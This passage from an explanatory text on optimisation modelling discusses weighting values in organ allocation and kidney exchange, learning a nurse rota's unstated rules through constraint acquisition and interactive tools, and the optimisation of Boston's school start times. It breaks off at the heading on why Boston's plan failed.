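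The team that did this work included Bertsimas and Trichakis. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) report that they cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They could then compare thousands of policies, and they built an interactive website where committee members could explore the results. OPTN slides describe the optimisation as a way to narrow the options to those with an "acceptable equity versus utility balance", and to inform the committee's choice of weights. The committee chooses the weights, and was still working on them with the MIT researchers as of a January 2025 OPTN update. But deciding which balances are "acceptable" is also a judgement, and whoever makes it removes options before the committee chooses.

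### Do formulas hide values or expose them?

Laufer and colleagues argue that a modeller can mishandle a value in any part of a formulation. She may omit it, as the ward's first formulation omitted rest. She may also make it a constraint when it should have been the goal. If a city requires a housing developer to include some rent-stabilised flats, a developer who maximises profit will build exactly the minimum. They also discuss public transport, where a city can hire private companies that maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poorer neighbourhoods, or run an agency that maximises access within a budget. Both formulations include access and money, but they can lead to very different services.

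The opposite mistake is to make a value the sole objective when it should be a constraint or be weighed against other goals. A car is safest when it stays parked, so car makers who say they aim to build the safest car cannot be aiming for safety alone. On the ward, a solver whose only objective was to maximise the nurses' rest would assign no shifts to any of the three.

Their last objection is to the word "optimal". A suitable formula can make any rota optimal, so a manager can choose the rota first and write the formula afterwards. They add that calling a policy optimal is a category error when neither the decision nor the goal is clear.

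A defender of optimisation can reply that informal decisions involve the same trade-offs, but nobody can see them. If the manager pencils in 3-3-1 on the staff-room calendar, she too has weighed money against fairness, as though w were between 30 and 40. To use a formula, she has to write down a value for w, and Cleo can ask why it isn't 45. Laufer and colleagues accept part of this argument, calling optimisation a systematic way of balancing interests and suggesting that documenting its use would help outsiders hold institutions to account.

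The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs shows both the benefit and the limits of writing a trade-off down. The researchers who found its bias could trace the cause because they had the objective function as well as the inputs and outputs. But Laufer and colleagues quote them as saying that this access was unusual. Writing down a trade-off helps little if the public never sees it. Even a published formula shows only the values included in it, so readers have nothing to question when a value is left out.

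The objection to constraints applies only when more of something would be better and the modeller set a minimum because it was easier to write. If eleven hours of rest between shifts is enough, a schedule that gives exactly eleven does no harm.

The arithmetic gives some protection against formulas written after the fact. Once the ward has agreed to use a fixed weight, w, for each night of the gap, the manager can't justify 4-2-1 with any value of w. She would have to change the measure or add a rule, and her staff could ask why. But she could still look at the rotas, decide she likes 3-3-1, and set w to 35 to justify it. To prevent that, the ward would have to agree on w before anyone knows whom it favours.

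### Choosing between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues tried to get such numbers from the public for kidney exchange, which serves patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. Two such pairs can swap donors, or several pairs can form a cycle in which each patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. Surgeons do all the transplants in a cycle simultaneously, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges therefore allow only short cycles, typically of up to two, three or four pairs. A donor without a patient can also start a chain of transplants.

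Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give the standard integer program:

```
maximise    the sum of w_c x_c over all permitted cycles and chains c
subject to  each patient-donor pair is in at most one chosen cycle or chain
            x_c is 1 if the exchange uses c, and 0 if it does not
```

The weight w_c is the sum of the weights of the transplants in c. If every transplant has weight 1, the program maximises the number of transplants. Most exchanges use other weights, which committees often set in an opaque and ad hoc way.

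Even when every transplant counts the same, the program may have several best solutions. In their example, one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both, so one type B patient goes without a kidney, and which one depends on details of the solver.

To break such ties deliberately, they first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Age was the most popular, with 80 for and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health came second with 53, and general health third with 44. Having dependants had only 18, so they kept the first three.

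They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw every pair and chose which patient in each should get the only kidney.

To turn the 8,092 answers into weights, the study used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. Every profile i has a score pᵢ, and the probability that a respondent prefers i to j is

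```
P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)
```

A statistical program finds the scores that best fit the answers. Only their ratios matter, so the top profile gets a score of 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.036 |
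| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the first two scores, about 81 per cent of respondents would choose the healthy young patient over the one with cancer in remission, since 1/1.236 is 0.81. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much they care, so they do not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone very slightly preferred one patient, that patient's score would be enormous.

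Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because the respondents had never compared different numbers of patients, such as two young ones against three old ones. They therefore used a strict order of priorities. The program first finds the largest number of patients it can match, Q. It then solves the problem again, maximising the matched patients' total score under the constraint that it must match at least Q patients.

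They tested this in 20 five-year simulations, with a new matching every day and a 50 per cent chance that each match would go ahead. Both the ordinary and the new algorithm matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. But the ordinary algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

Nearly all of the change between the two algorithms was in the chances of hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. The sizes of the scores made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with eight evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results were almost the same. In the ward example, by contrast, the size of the penalty w determined the result.

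### Objections to the survey

Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not represent the public. They spent an average of seven minutes on the whole survey and had no expert to tell them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The profiles also used only two ages, while real patients have many. Leaving race out of the profiles prevents the algorithm from using it directly, but subtler biases could remain.

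Later studies tested whether people give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Respondents rarely changed their answers on easy cases, where nearly everybody agreed, but did so about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on controversial ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6 to 20 per cent among 404 people, with more changes when the cases involved more trade-offs. They ask whether the earlier or later answer should count when somebody changes their mind. The later one seems better if the person has thought about it, but neither is very reliable if the person was tired.

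This is less of a problem for the tie-breaking scheme than for a system that imitates one person, because random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of answers and only the order of the profiles mattered in the simulations. But slips are most common in close cases, where the order is in doubt.

Averaging doesn't help if the formula doesn't match how people judge. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about similar choices. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as counting an attribute only beyond a certain level, which a plain weighted sum can't represent. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Freedman and colleagues estimated a separate score for each of the eight profiles, so their model could represent some of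 these rules, but with more attributes the number of profiles would soon become unmanageable.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that asking people to choose between two patients confuses means with ends, and that one should instead ask what the whole system ought to achieve. The kidney simulations illustrate the problem. None of the 28 questions mentioned blood type, so no respondent could have known that their answers would mostly affect patients with hard-to-match blood.

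They instead asked people to compare two sets of results for the American heart transplant system. Each set gave six figures, including the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. From about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm estimated how much weight each respondent gave to each figure. Years of life got the highest average weight, at 0.37, and distance the lowest, at 0.04. The weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of people's answers to ten further questions.

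They then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted sum and tested it on historical data from 2019. The trained policy achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent under the current American rules. Simply giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require a survey. The trained policy's extra three points came with more transplants for both disadvantaged groups. All of these percentages are calculated with the respondents' own weights, so they show that the policy serves those weights well, but not that the weights are right.

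The 26 respondents, all from academic communities, disagreed. The average weight they gave to transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match, including everyone with blood type O, was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the answers, which they describe as one of many possible ways to combine them.

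## Drawing out requirements that people have not stated

The kidney and heart surveys asked people to weigh factors that somebody had already listed. Nobody had listed the ward's three-night rule, which came up only because the solver gave Ana seven nights and somebody objected. Modellers use the term "elicitation" for getting people to state their rules, preferences and priorities.

### Why people leave rules out

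Some rules go unstated because they are habits. A head nurse who has drawn up rotas by hand for ten years may never have given anyone a fourth night or had to say why. If a modeller asks her for the ward's rules, she will probably list the ones people argue about, such as leave and weekends. Other rules seem too obvious to mention, like the limit on salt that Dantzig's doctor left out.

Often nobody knows all the requirements. For a staff rota, the payroll office knows the overtime agreement, an employee knows about his evening class and the manager knows the budget. Each may assume that someone else has told the modeller.

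Some requirements become clear only when a proposal breaks them. Cleo may never have thought about a minimum number of nights until she saw a rota that gave her only one night. If the modeller had interviewed her the week before, she would not have mentioned a minimum.

### What modellers say about it

Lawless and colleagues asked 15 modellers in the United States how this works in practice. Each had completed at least one real optimisation project, in fields from farming to defence. Six were PhD students. In interviews that averaged 44 minutes, they described one or two past projects and drew diagrams of the work. The researchers labelled the transcripts line by line and grouped the labels into 17 themes.

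An optimisation project can be divided into six stages: problem elicitation, data processing, model development, implementation, validation and deployment. The first stage rarely produces a complete list of rules. Clients' first descriptions were often vague or contradictory, and the people with hands-on knowledge could be hard to reach. One transport analyst, speaking loosely, said that as far as the customer was concerned, "99% of the time, something was not included in the model". The customer would object to a solution, the analyst would answer "you didn't tell me that", and the model would need another update.

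Modellers often discovered unstated requirements by showing draft solutions to people who knew the work and listening to their criticism. A software engineer on an education project called this "the best way for them to look at it with a critical eye". Large solutions were hard to read, so it helped to show small examples and familiar pictures, such as a sample course schedule for school administrators.

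Data can also reveal gaps in the stated requirements. One consultant wrote a program that flagged real data that broke an assumption. On the ward, a similar check might find an old rota with four nights beside Ana's name, and the modeller could ask whether that was a mistake or an exception.

Lawless and colleagues interviewed only modellers, not managers, domain experts or end users, so some customers may have mentioned the rule and the modeller missed it. They recruited participants through personal contacts, a conference talk, advertisements and referrals, and the participants spoke from memory. Their accounts are good evidence that omissions are common and that drafts expose many of them, but we can't tell from these interviews how many omissions remain after everyone has approved the draft.

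### Learning rules from yes and no

A manager who can't state her rules can usually tell a good rota from a bad one. Research on constraint acquisition tries to build a formulation from such judgements. Some methods learn from past solutions, while others question a user. In *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data and Positive and Negative Example Solutions*, Simonis (2026) describes this person as "a hypothetical user who knows the problem, but cannot express the constraints directly".

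QuAcq, the method that Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2020) describe in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, works by questions. The software first makes a long list of candidate rules, by applying every type of rule it has to every group of variables that the rule could fit. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find an example that obeys every rule learned so far but breaks at least one candidate.
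2. Ask the person whether the example is acceptable.
3. After a yes, delete every candidate that the example breaks, because an acceptable solution cannot break a real rule.
4. After a no, at least one of the broken candidates is real. Show smaller parts of the example until the answers identify it, then add it to the learned rules.

The software stops when step 1 fails. Any candidates still on the list then follow from the rules it has learned.

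Suppose the ward's list has only five candidates:

- Nobody works more than three nights.
- Nobody works more than four nights.
- Everybody works at least one night.
- Nobody works two nights in a row.
- Cleo works on Saturday.

Only the three-night cap is a real rule, but the software doesn't have that information. Three questions are enough to find it.

| What the manager sees | Answer | What follows |
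|---|---|---|
| Ana Monday to Wednesday, Ben Thursday to Saturday, Cleo Sunday | Yes | Two nights in a row are allowed, and Cleo need not work on Saturday |
| Ana Monday to Thursday, Ben Friday to Sunday | No | Either the three-night cap or the one-night minimum is real |
| Ana's week alone: on from Monday to Thursday, then off | No | The three-night cap is real |

The last row is a partial query, which shows only some of the variables. It leaves out Cleo's week, so the manager's objection can't be about Cleo having no work. A yes to a partial query means only that the part shown breaks no rule. The solver would work out whether the rota could be completed, so the manager doesn't have to.

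The software can now stop, since any rota that obeys the three-night cap also obeys the four-night cap. Such a rota also gives everybody at least one night, because two nurses working three nights each cover only six nights.

If a system can ask only about complete solutions, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. QuAcq also asks about partial solutions, repeatedly splitting an example in half to find a rule it breaks, so the number of questions needed to find one rule grows only with the logarithm of the example's size.

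### How many questions?

The number of questions is still high. Bessiere and colleagues tested QuAcq on a small logic puzzle about what four families bought and how each paid, and it needed 177 questions. The better-known zebra puzzle took 556. The rules of Sudoku took about 6,850, which is 19 hours of answering at ten seconds a question, and even then the software could not prove within its time limit that it had finished.

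*Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023) describes software that reduced the number of questions people had to answer by up to 72 per cent. The software trains a classifier on the candidate rules it has already confirmed or deleted, then uses it to predict which of the remaining ones are real and to choose better questions. This works because people's rules tend to follow patterns. If the software has learned that two shifts on Monday need different nurses, the same is probably true of Tuesday. The classifier helped little on a problem with random rules.

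One of their tests was a roster of 18 nurses over seven days, with three shifts a day and five nurses on each. The software had 32,760 candidate constraints, of which 885 were actual requirements. A head nurse could express all 885 by saying that nobody works twice in a day or goes from the last shift of one day to the first shift of the next. The software had to treat each pair of places on the roster separately because its rules could compare only two variables at a time.

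Newer methods therefore include rules about whole groups of variables and start from past solutions. In *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025) give their software rules that count how often a value appears in a group, the same form as the ward's three-night cap. The software identifies rules that might hold from five example solutions, then asks questions to test them. Learning the rules of Sudoku took 808 questions, compared with 6,672 for an older method that started from nothing. For a nurse roster, the paper gives two totals, 275 and 423 questions, which would take about 46 and 71 minutes at ten seconds per question.

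The software needs to ask questions because a few examples contain coincidences. If Cleo happened to work on Saturday in all five old rotas, the software would propose a rule that she must. When Balafas and colleagues skipped the testing phase, the learned rules accepted only 33 per cent of a sample of valid nurse rosters, or 24 per cent in their second set of results. Every roster the rules accepted was valid, so the false rules had made the formulation too strict. The software can also correct a proposed rule that covers too many people. If Ana and Ben have a three-night cap but Cleo has agreed to four, the answer to a question about Cleo refutes the general cap, and the software then tests the cap on smaller groups. With 50 examples instead of five, 75 questions were enough.

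Rules learned for one week and three nurses may not carry over to a month and five nurses. Simonis's tool therefore compares problems of different sizes and keeps only the patterns that hold in all of them. It reads or calculates any numbers in the rules from the input data. It also describes the rules in ordinary language so that a user can reject any that make no sense. The tool still needs correctly labelled examples, which a new ward does not have.

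### Tired answers and missing candidates

In the experiments by Balafas and colleagues, a program that already had the true rules answered the questions, without the lapses of attention a person might have. A manager who got 1 per cent of 275 questions wrong would give the software about three false answers.

One wrong answer may be enough to do damage. Suppose the manager glances at a rota with four nights for Ana and three for Ben, and says yes by mistake. The software permanently deletes the three-night cap. It then shows her a rota that gives somebody five nights, she says no, and it learns a four-night cap. The solver returns the 4-3-0 rota she mistakenly approved, at 1,460 euros. Tsouros and colleagues leave wrong answers to future work. According to Simonis, other researchers have studied errors in the data and questions that the user can't answer.

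QuAcq also assumes that every real rule is on the list of candidates or follows from rules that are. If the ward bans night shifts before a training day and the formulation has no variable for training days, no question can reveal the ban. The software would still finish and produce a list of rules that looks complete.

### Correcting a draft

In interactive optimisation, a person changes part of a proposed solution or adds a rule, and the solver reworks the rest. Suppose the manager likes the 3-3-1 rota but wants Cleo on Saturday. She fixes that night, the solver rearranges the others, and the cost stays at 1,520 euros. If she also fixes Cleo's Sunday, the cost rises to 1,560 euros. She learns what each request costs before she commits to it. San Francisco's school district used a tool like this to work on its start times.

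Reviewing drafts takes less of people's attention than answering QuAcq's questions. A solver optimises as far as its stated rules allow, so its drafts tend to break the missing rules that affect the objective. QuAcq has to settle every candidate rule on its list, including rules that would never change the rota. But each draft exposes only the rules it happens to break. Dantzig found one problem at a time in his menus, and needed a new menu to find the next.

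Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, make nine recommendations for such tools. They checked 15 earlier systems and found that none met all nine. They then built a tool that met them all and tested it with ten people who had no background in computing or optimisation.

| Recommendation | In the 15 earlier systems | Response of the ten participants |
|---|---|---|
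| Show solutions and constraints in a familiar form | All showed solutions, most showed constraints | Most gave 4 out of 5 |
| Let users change the constraints and the objective | About half | Average of 4.5 out of 5 for flexibility |
| Let users change a solution by hand and see the effect at once | About half | Most gave 5 out of 5 |
| Keep a gallery of solutions | Rare | Average of 3 out of 5 |
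| Let users lock the good parts and solve the rest again | About half | Nine found it very useful, one useful |
| Show solutions side by side | Rare | All found it useful, but few spent long comparing |
| Generate good solutions that differ from one another | About half | Most found them useful as starting points |
| Show the solver's progress | Rare | Mixed |
| Keep a history of solutions | Rare | All thought it essential to be able to go back |

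The participants planned visits by electricians in three vans to 12 customers, each available only at certain times. Their first task was to shorten the total distance in a draft plan. Working by hand for up to five minutes, eight of the ten improved on the draft, but nobody found the best plan. All ten found the best plan once they could ask the solver to rework theirs. The tool averaged 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

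Later tasks added requirements that the tool could not express directly. One customer did not want a particular electrician, but the tool could only assign a customer to a van, not keep them away from one. Most participants assigned the customer to one of the other two electricians, which satisfied the request but also ruled out the third, whom the customer had not objected to. A planner who uses such workarounds every day may gradually fill the formulation with rules that are stricter than necessary.

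The study shows that people with no training can give a solver a requirement once they know what it is. The researchers supplied the requests, so the study doesn't test whether drafts help people discover requirements. The participants also weren't at risk of losing customers of their own.

The study by Liu and colleagues contains a hint of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. After a first look at the alternatives, most participants picked one plan and kept improving it. In the last task, three got stuck, switched to a different plan and did better. The researchers suspect that participants stayed with one plan partly because of the time limits and the simple problems, and some participants said they would have compared more plans with more time.

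Locking may make anchoring worse. It keeps the new solution close to the old one, which users find easier to follow, but it also stops the solver from reaching a very different solution that might suit them better. A manager who starts from 3-3-1 and fixes one night at a time may end up with an improved version of 3-3-1 without ever considering 3-2-2. Showing her both at the start would help if she considers each of them.

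### Asking why

If the manager doesn't want to make the same correction every week, somebody has to find the reason for it, or software has to infer the reason from past corrections.

Comparing two similar drafts is a good way to start. These two both cost 1,520 euros:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Mon, Tue, Wed | Thu, Fri, Sat | Sun |
| Spread out | Mon, Wed, Fri | Tue, Thu, Sat | Sun |

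The manager accepted the rota with blocks when the software prompted her about it, but she may still prefer the other one. A yes-or-no question about one rota can't reveal that preference, because her answer shows only whether she would refuse that rota.

The manager's choice alone doesn't reveal a rule. She may think that nobody should work three nights in a row, which calls for a soft constraint with a penalty for the third night. Or she may know that Ana has a class on Tuesdays, which concerns only Ana's availability. The modeller has to ask why she chose as she did, and can then test her answer on a new example. If she says that nobody should work three nights in a row but is happy to see Cleo do it, her concern was probably about Ana or Ben.

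Constraint acquisition can also take fewer questions when users give reasons for their answers. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) describes an early system called Matchmaker, in which a user who rejected an example had to name a rule that it broke. QuAcq needs only a yes or no, but Bessiere and colleagues explain that it could use more detailed answers. If the manager says "it's something in Ana's week", the software can skip the search for the variables involved. If she says "nobody works four nights", it can skip the search for the rule as well. According to Balafas and colleagues, a system built by Mechqrane and colleagues uses a language model to extract the broken rule from a written explanation, and it needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than QuAcq.

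These methods are for people who can't state their rules, and such people may also find some of the questions hard to answer. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) notes that richer types of question reduce the number of questions needed but demand more expertise from the person answering. A head nurse may easily say what is wrong with a particular rota but struggle to say whether the same objection applies to every nurse in every week.

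### When no rota is possible

Rules can also come to light when they conflict. Suppose Ana is on leave for the whole week, while Ben and Cleo still have their caps.

```
A₁ = … = A₇ = 0                        Ana is on leave
B₁ + … + B₇ ≤ 3                        Ben works at most three nights
C₁ + … + C₇ ≤ 3                        Cleo works at most three nights
Aₜ + Bₜ + Cₜ = 1   for t = 1, …, 7     every night has one nurse
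```

Adding up the last line over the week gives seven nights of work. The first three lines allow at most six, so the problem is infeasible.

For a manager with a hundred rules, a minimal conflicting set (the irreducible infeasible subsystem of the earlier budget example) is more useful than the word "infeasible" alone. Here the set contains ten rules: Ana's leave, counted as one rule, the two caps and the seven nightly requirements. Ana's own three-night cap is not in the set because it makes no difference while she is away.

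A simple way to find such a set is to remove the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if the problem becomes feasible without it. The software discards Ana's cap because the problem is still infeasible without it, and keeps Ben's cap because removing it makes a rota possible. After one pass through the list, only a minimal conflicting set is left. QuickXplain saves time by removing rules in blocks, and QuAcq uses a similar technique to find the variables responsible for a "no" answer.

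The list shows the manager where she has a choice. She must then decide which rule to relax, and by how much. The table gives the cheapest result for each option, with nights listed in the order Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| Rule that gives way | By one night | Dropped altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's leave | 1-3-3, 1,640 euros | 3-3-1, 1,520 euros |
| Ben's cap | 0-4-3, 1,660 euros | 0-7-0, 1,540 euros |
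| Cleo's cap | 0-3-4, 1,700 euros | 0-3-4, 1,700 euros |
| Cover on one night | 0-3-3, 1,440 euros | 0-3-3, 1,440 euros |

The cheapest option leaves the patients without a nurse for a night. The solver cannot rank that as worse than calling Ana back from holiday unless somebody has assigned a penalty to each. Dropping a rule is also riskier than easing it. If the manager deletes Ben's cap, she gets another rota with one nurse working all seven nights.

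Many wards would hire an agency nurse, which isn't an option in the table. A conflicting set contains only rules already in the formulation, so the modeller can use it to find rules to weaken but not to discover that the ward could bring in a fourth person. The modeller would have to add the agency nurse as a new set of variables, with her own rate.

A problem may also have several conflicts. If Ben and Cleo both have a class on Thursday evenings, nobody can cover Thursday, whatever their caps. A tool that reports one conflicting set may report only the conflict over the caps. The manager could then persuade Ben to work a fourth night and find the problem still infeasible. Ana coming in on Thursday would solve both conflicts, but the manager can't know that until she has seen both.

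In the last task Liu and colleagues gave their participants, a van broke down partway through the day. Some participants locked all 12 customers to their vans to stop the solver from using the broken one. This worked for one of them, but the others' locks conflicted and the solver couldn't improve the plan. Nine of the ten participants eventually found a valid plan, three of them entirely by hand. A list of the conflicting locks might have saved them some time.

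The manager's decision can also correct a rule. If Ben agrees to a fourth night and everyone thinks this reasonable, the ward's rule has an exception for weeks when a colleague is away. Nobody mentioned this exception earlier, perhaps because all the staff were available then.

### Weeks that rarely happen

Exceptions of this kind are hard to elicit. Interviews depend on what people remember, and past rotas may contain few emergencies. Draft rotas are based on current data, so a missing rule stays hidden as long as the cheapest rota happens to obey it. QuAcq can construct unusual weeks that no one has worked, but only from the variables and types of rule it already has.

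The modeller can instead invent unusual data and show people the resulting drafts. The modellers who spoke to Lawless and colleagues tested extreme values and unusual cases, and the transport analyst sometimes had to write a program to generate the data. Liu and colleagues' tasks had a similar effect. Participants who struggled with them asked for new kinds of lock, such as one that stops the solver from adding or removing any of a van's customers.

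For the ward, the modeller could run the solver with Ana on leave, with two nurses ill on the same night, and with Cleo's rate cut to 190 euros. The head nurse should see the results, and so should Ana, Ben and Cleo, since it was Cleo who noticed that one night's pay was too little. Somebody still has to think of the unusual weeks, and staff on a ward that has never lost power at night may not think to ask who could come in if it did.

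## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

A ward manager can read a draft rota and fix it before anyone works a shift, but a city's school timetable is harder to check because it affects tens of thousands of families, each of whom knows things the modeller doesn't. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on two such timetables. Boston withdrew the first in 2017, about two weeks after a unanimous vote. San Francisco adopted the second in 2021 and saves more than $5 million a year.

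### Why start times affect the number of buses

An American school bus can serve several schools each morning if they start at different times. It might bring children to one school for 7:30, to another for 8:30 and to a third for 9:30. If all three schools started at 8:30, the district would need three buses.

A district has to consider its other schools when it sets one school's start time. INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, reports in *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* that changing one Boston school's start time in 2016 unexpectedly added more than a million dollars to the district's costs.

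School start times also determine when parents can leave for work and how long teenagers sleep. The body clock shifts during puberty, so teenagers struggle to fall asleep early. The American Academy of Pediatrics therefore recommends that their school day start no earlier than 8:30. In Boston, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00. Families and staff there mostly favoured times between 8:00 and 8:30, but giving every school such a time would have been "incredibly expensive", according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a news explainer.

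### Routing the buses

In April 2017 Boston's school district ran a contest for a better way to plan its bus routes. Delarue and Martin, then doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won it with their professor, Dimitris Bertsimas. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe their program, which works in four steps:

1. Assign each student to a bus stop within walking distance, using few stops.
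2. Link each school's stops into bus trips in several different ways, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides.
3. Pick one of these sets of trips for each school, so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible.
4. Combine the chosen trips into a day's work for each bus.

The third step brings most of the improvement. The set of trips that uses the fewest buses at one school may be bad for the district, because its long trips leave buses no time to serve a second school. In simulated districts, generating two sets of trips per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by 20 per cent.

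The routes that the district's staff drew by hand had used 650 buses, and the program's routes needed 530. To keep the transition smooth, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

The program also let officials see what a policy would cost before adopting it. Students of all ages had previously walked up to half a mile to their bus stop. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, officials learned that shorter walks for younger children would cost little, and most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile.

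### Choosing the start times

Planning bus routes for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the MIT team estimated the transport cost from pairs of bus trips. Let d be the number of minutes between the end of one trip and the start of the next, and T the longest gap for which it is worth using the same bus for both trips.

```
score for the pair = d/T − 1    if one bus can do both trips and d is less than T
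                   = 0          otherwise
```

Lower scores are better. If T is 40 minutes, a bus that waits 10 minutes between trips scores −0.75, and one that waits 30 minutes scores −0.25. Adding up these scores for two schools shows how well they can share buses at a given pair of start times.

Because this estimate is based only on pairs of schools, minimising it left too few schools with early or late starts, and the district then needed more buses. The team corrected this by adding another term that rewards spreading schools across the morning.

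Transport is one of several goals in the full model. The model gives each school exactly one start time and minimises a weighted sum of penalties, one for each goal. The district sets the weights. A goal can depend on the times of one or two schools, which is enough to express many requirements. For example, the model can keep two large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time and crowding the same train station.

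To solve the model, the program starts from some timetable and picks one or a few schools at random. It finds the best times for them while all the others stay fixed, and repeats this until the timetable stops improving. If it changes one school at a time, it can miss a better timetable that requires changing two schools' times at once. Running it from several random starting points reduces this risk, but there is no proof that the result is optimal, although a chart in the paper labels the timetable that Boston chose "Optimal".

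When the team optimised only for cost, it found a timetable that needed just 450 buses, but the district had other goals.

### What Boston asked its families

In autumn 2016 the district asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysts rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. They then averaged the answers for each school, counting parents twice as heavily as staff.

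Rescaling stops people who give extreme ratings from dominating the result, but it also removes information about how much each person has at stake. A parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start counts the same as one who merely prefers to sleep longer.

The answers were of limited use in any case, because parents at the same school disagreed. By the team's estimates, each extra point of average satisfaction could cost dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore stopped trying to optimise satisfaction and looked for broader goals that people shared. Its consultation produced four:

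- Have as many high school students as possible start after 8:00.
- Have as few elementary school pupils as possible finish after 4:00.
- Give priority to schools with many special education students.
- Save money on transport and spend it in classrooms.

The district also wanted to achieve these goals fairly across the city. The MIT team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and found that the first two goals could be met with few or no extra buses. Under the plan the district chose, the share of high school students starting before 8:00 fell from 74 to 6 per cent, and that of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 fell from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues put the savings at up to 18 million dollars. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, gives 12 million a year.

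### The vote and the withdrawal

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the reform. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, it approved a policy that all future timetables should optimise the stated goals, though some accounts say it approved the new schedule itself. A vote on policy alone would help explain why a revolt came so soon after a unanimous decision. People can easily agree that teenagers need sleep and that money should go to classrooms, but the individual start times angered families.

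About 85 per cent of schools would have changed their times, by a median of one hour. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that more than 8,000 people signed an online petition and some 80 testified against the schedule. Parents brought signs such as "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets" to a committee meeting, and five city councillors asked for a delay.

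About two weeks after the vote, the district shelved the timetable but kept the new bus routes and the policy of optimising the four goals.

### Missing from the model or rejected by the public?

The protesters' complaints fall into different groups, and a modeller could have dealt with only some of them.

None of the four goals penalised an early start for young children. The elementary goal penalised only late finishes, so a 7:15 start satisfied it. Buses still had to be in use throughout the morning, so when high schools moved out of the early slot, some elementary schools probably had to move into it. Similarly, the solver gave Ana all seven nights in the ward's first rota because nothing in the formulation penalised doing so.

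The model also seems to have left out siblings. Goodman reports that some families with children of different ages faced mornings in which the children left over a span of 90 minutes, on as many as three bus schedules. The model could have penalised different start times at two schools that share many families. Bertsimas and colleagues list several goals that involve pairs of schools, such as joint sports and keeping rival students apart, but they don't list siblings.

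The modellers did consider the size of the change. Their appendix lists limiting change from current start times among the possibilities they explored with the district. This requires only a penalty for each school, and the modeller can choose how the penalty grows with the number of minutes. If it grows in proportion, moving one school by two hours adds the same penalty as moving four schools by half an hour each. If it grows with the square of the minutes, the two-hour move adds 14,400 units and the four half-hour moves add 3,600 in total, so the solver will tend to make smaller changes at more schools. But limiting change was not one of the four goals, and the plan the district chose shows little sign of it.

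Other complaints were about results the district had asked for. Some parents objected that high schools would finish too late for jobs and after-school activities. Later high school hours were the main purpose of the reform, so changing the formulation would not have satisfied these parents unless the district gave up part of that goal. The district could have offered them something in return, such as later activities, tried to persuade them, or accepted their opposition.

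### Why did the plan fail?

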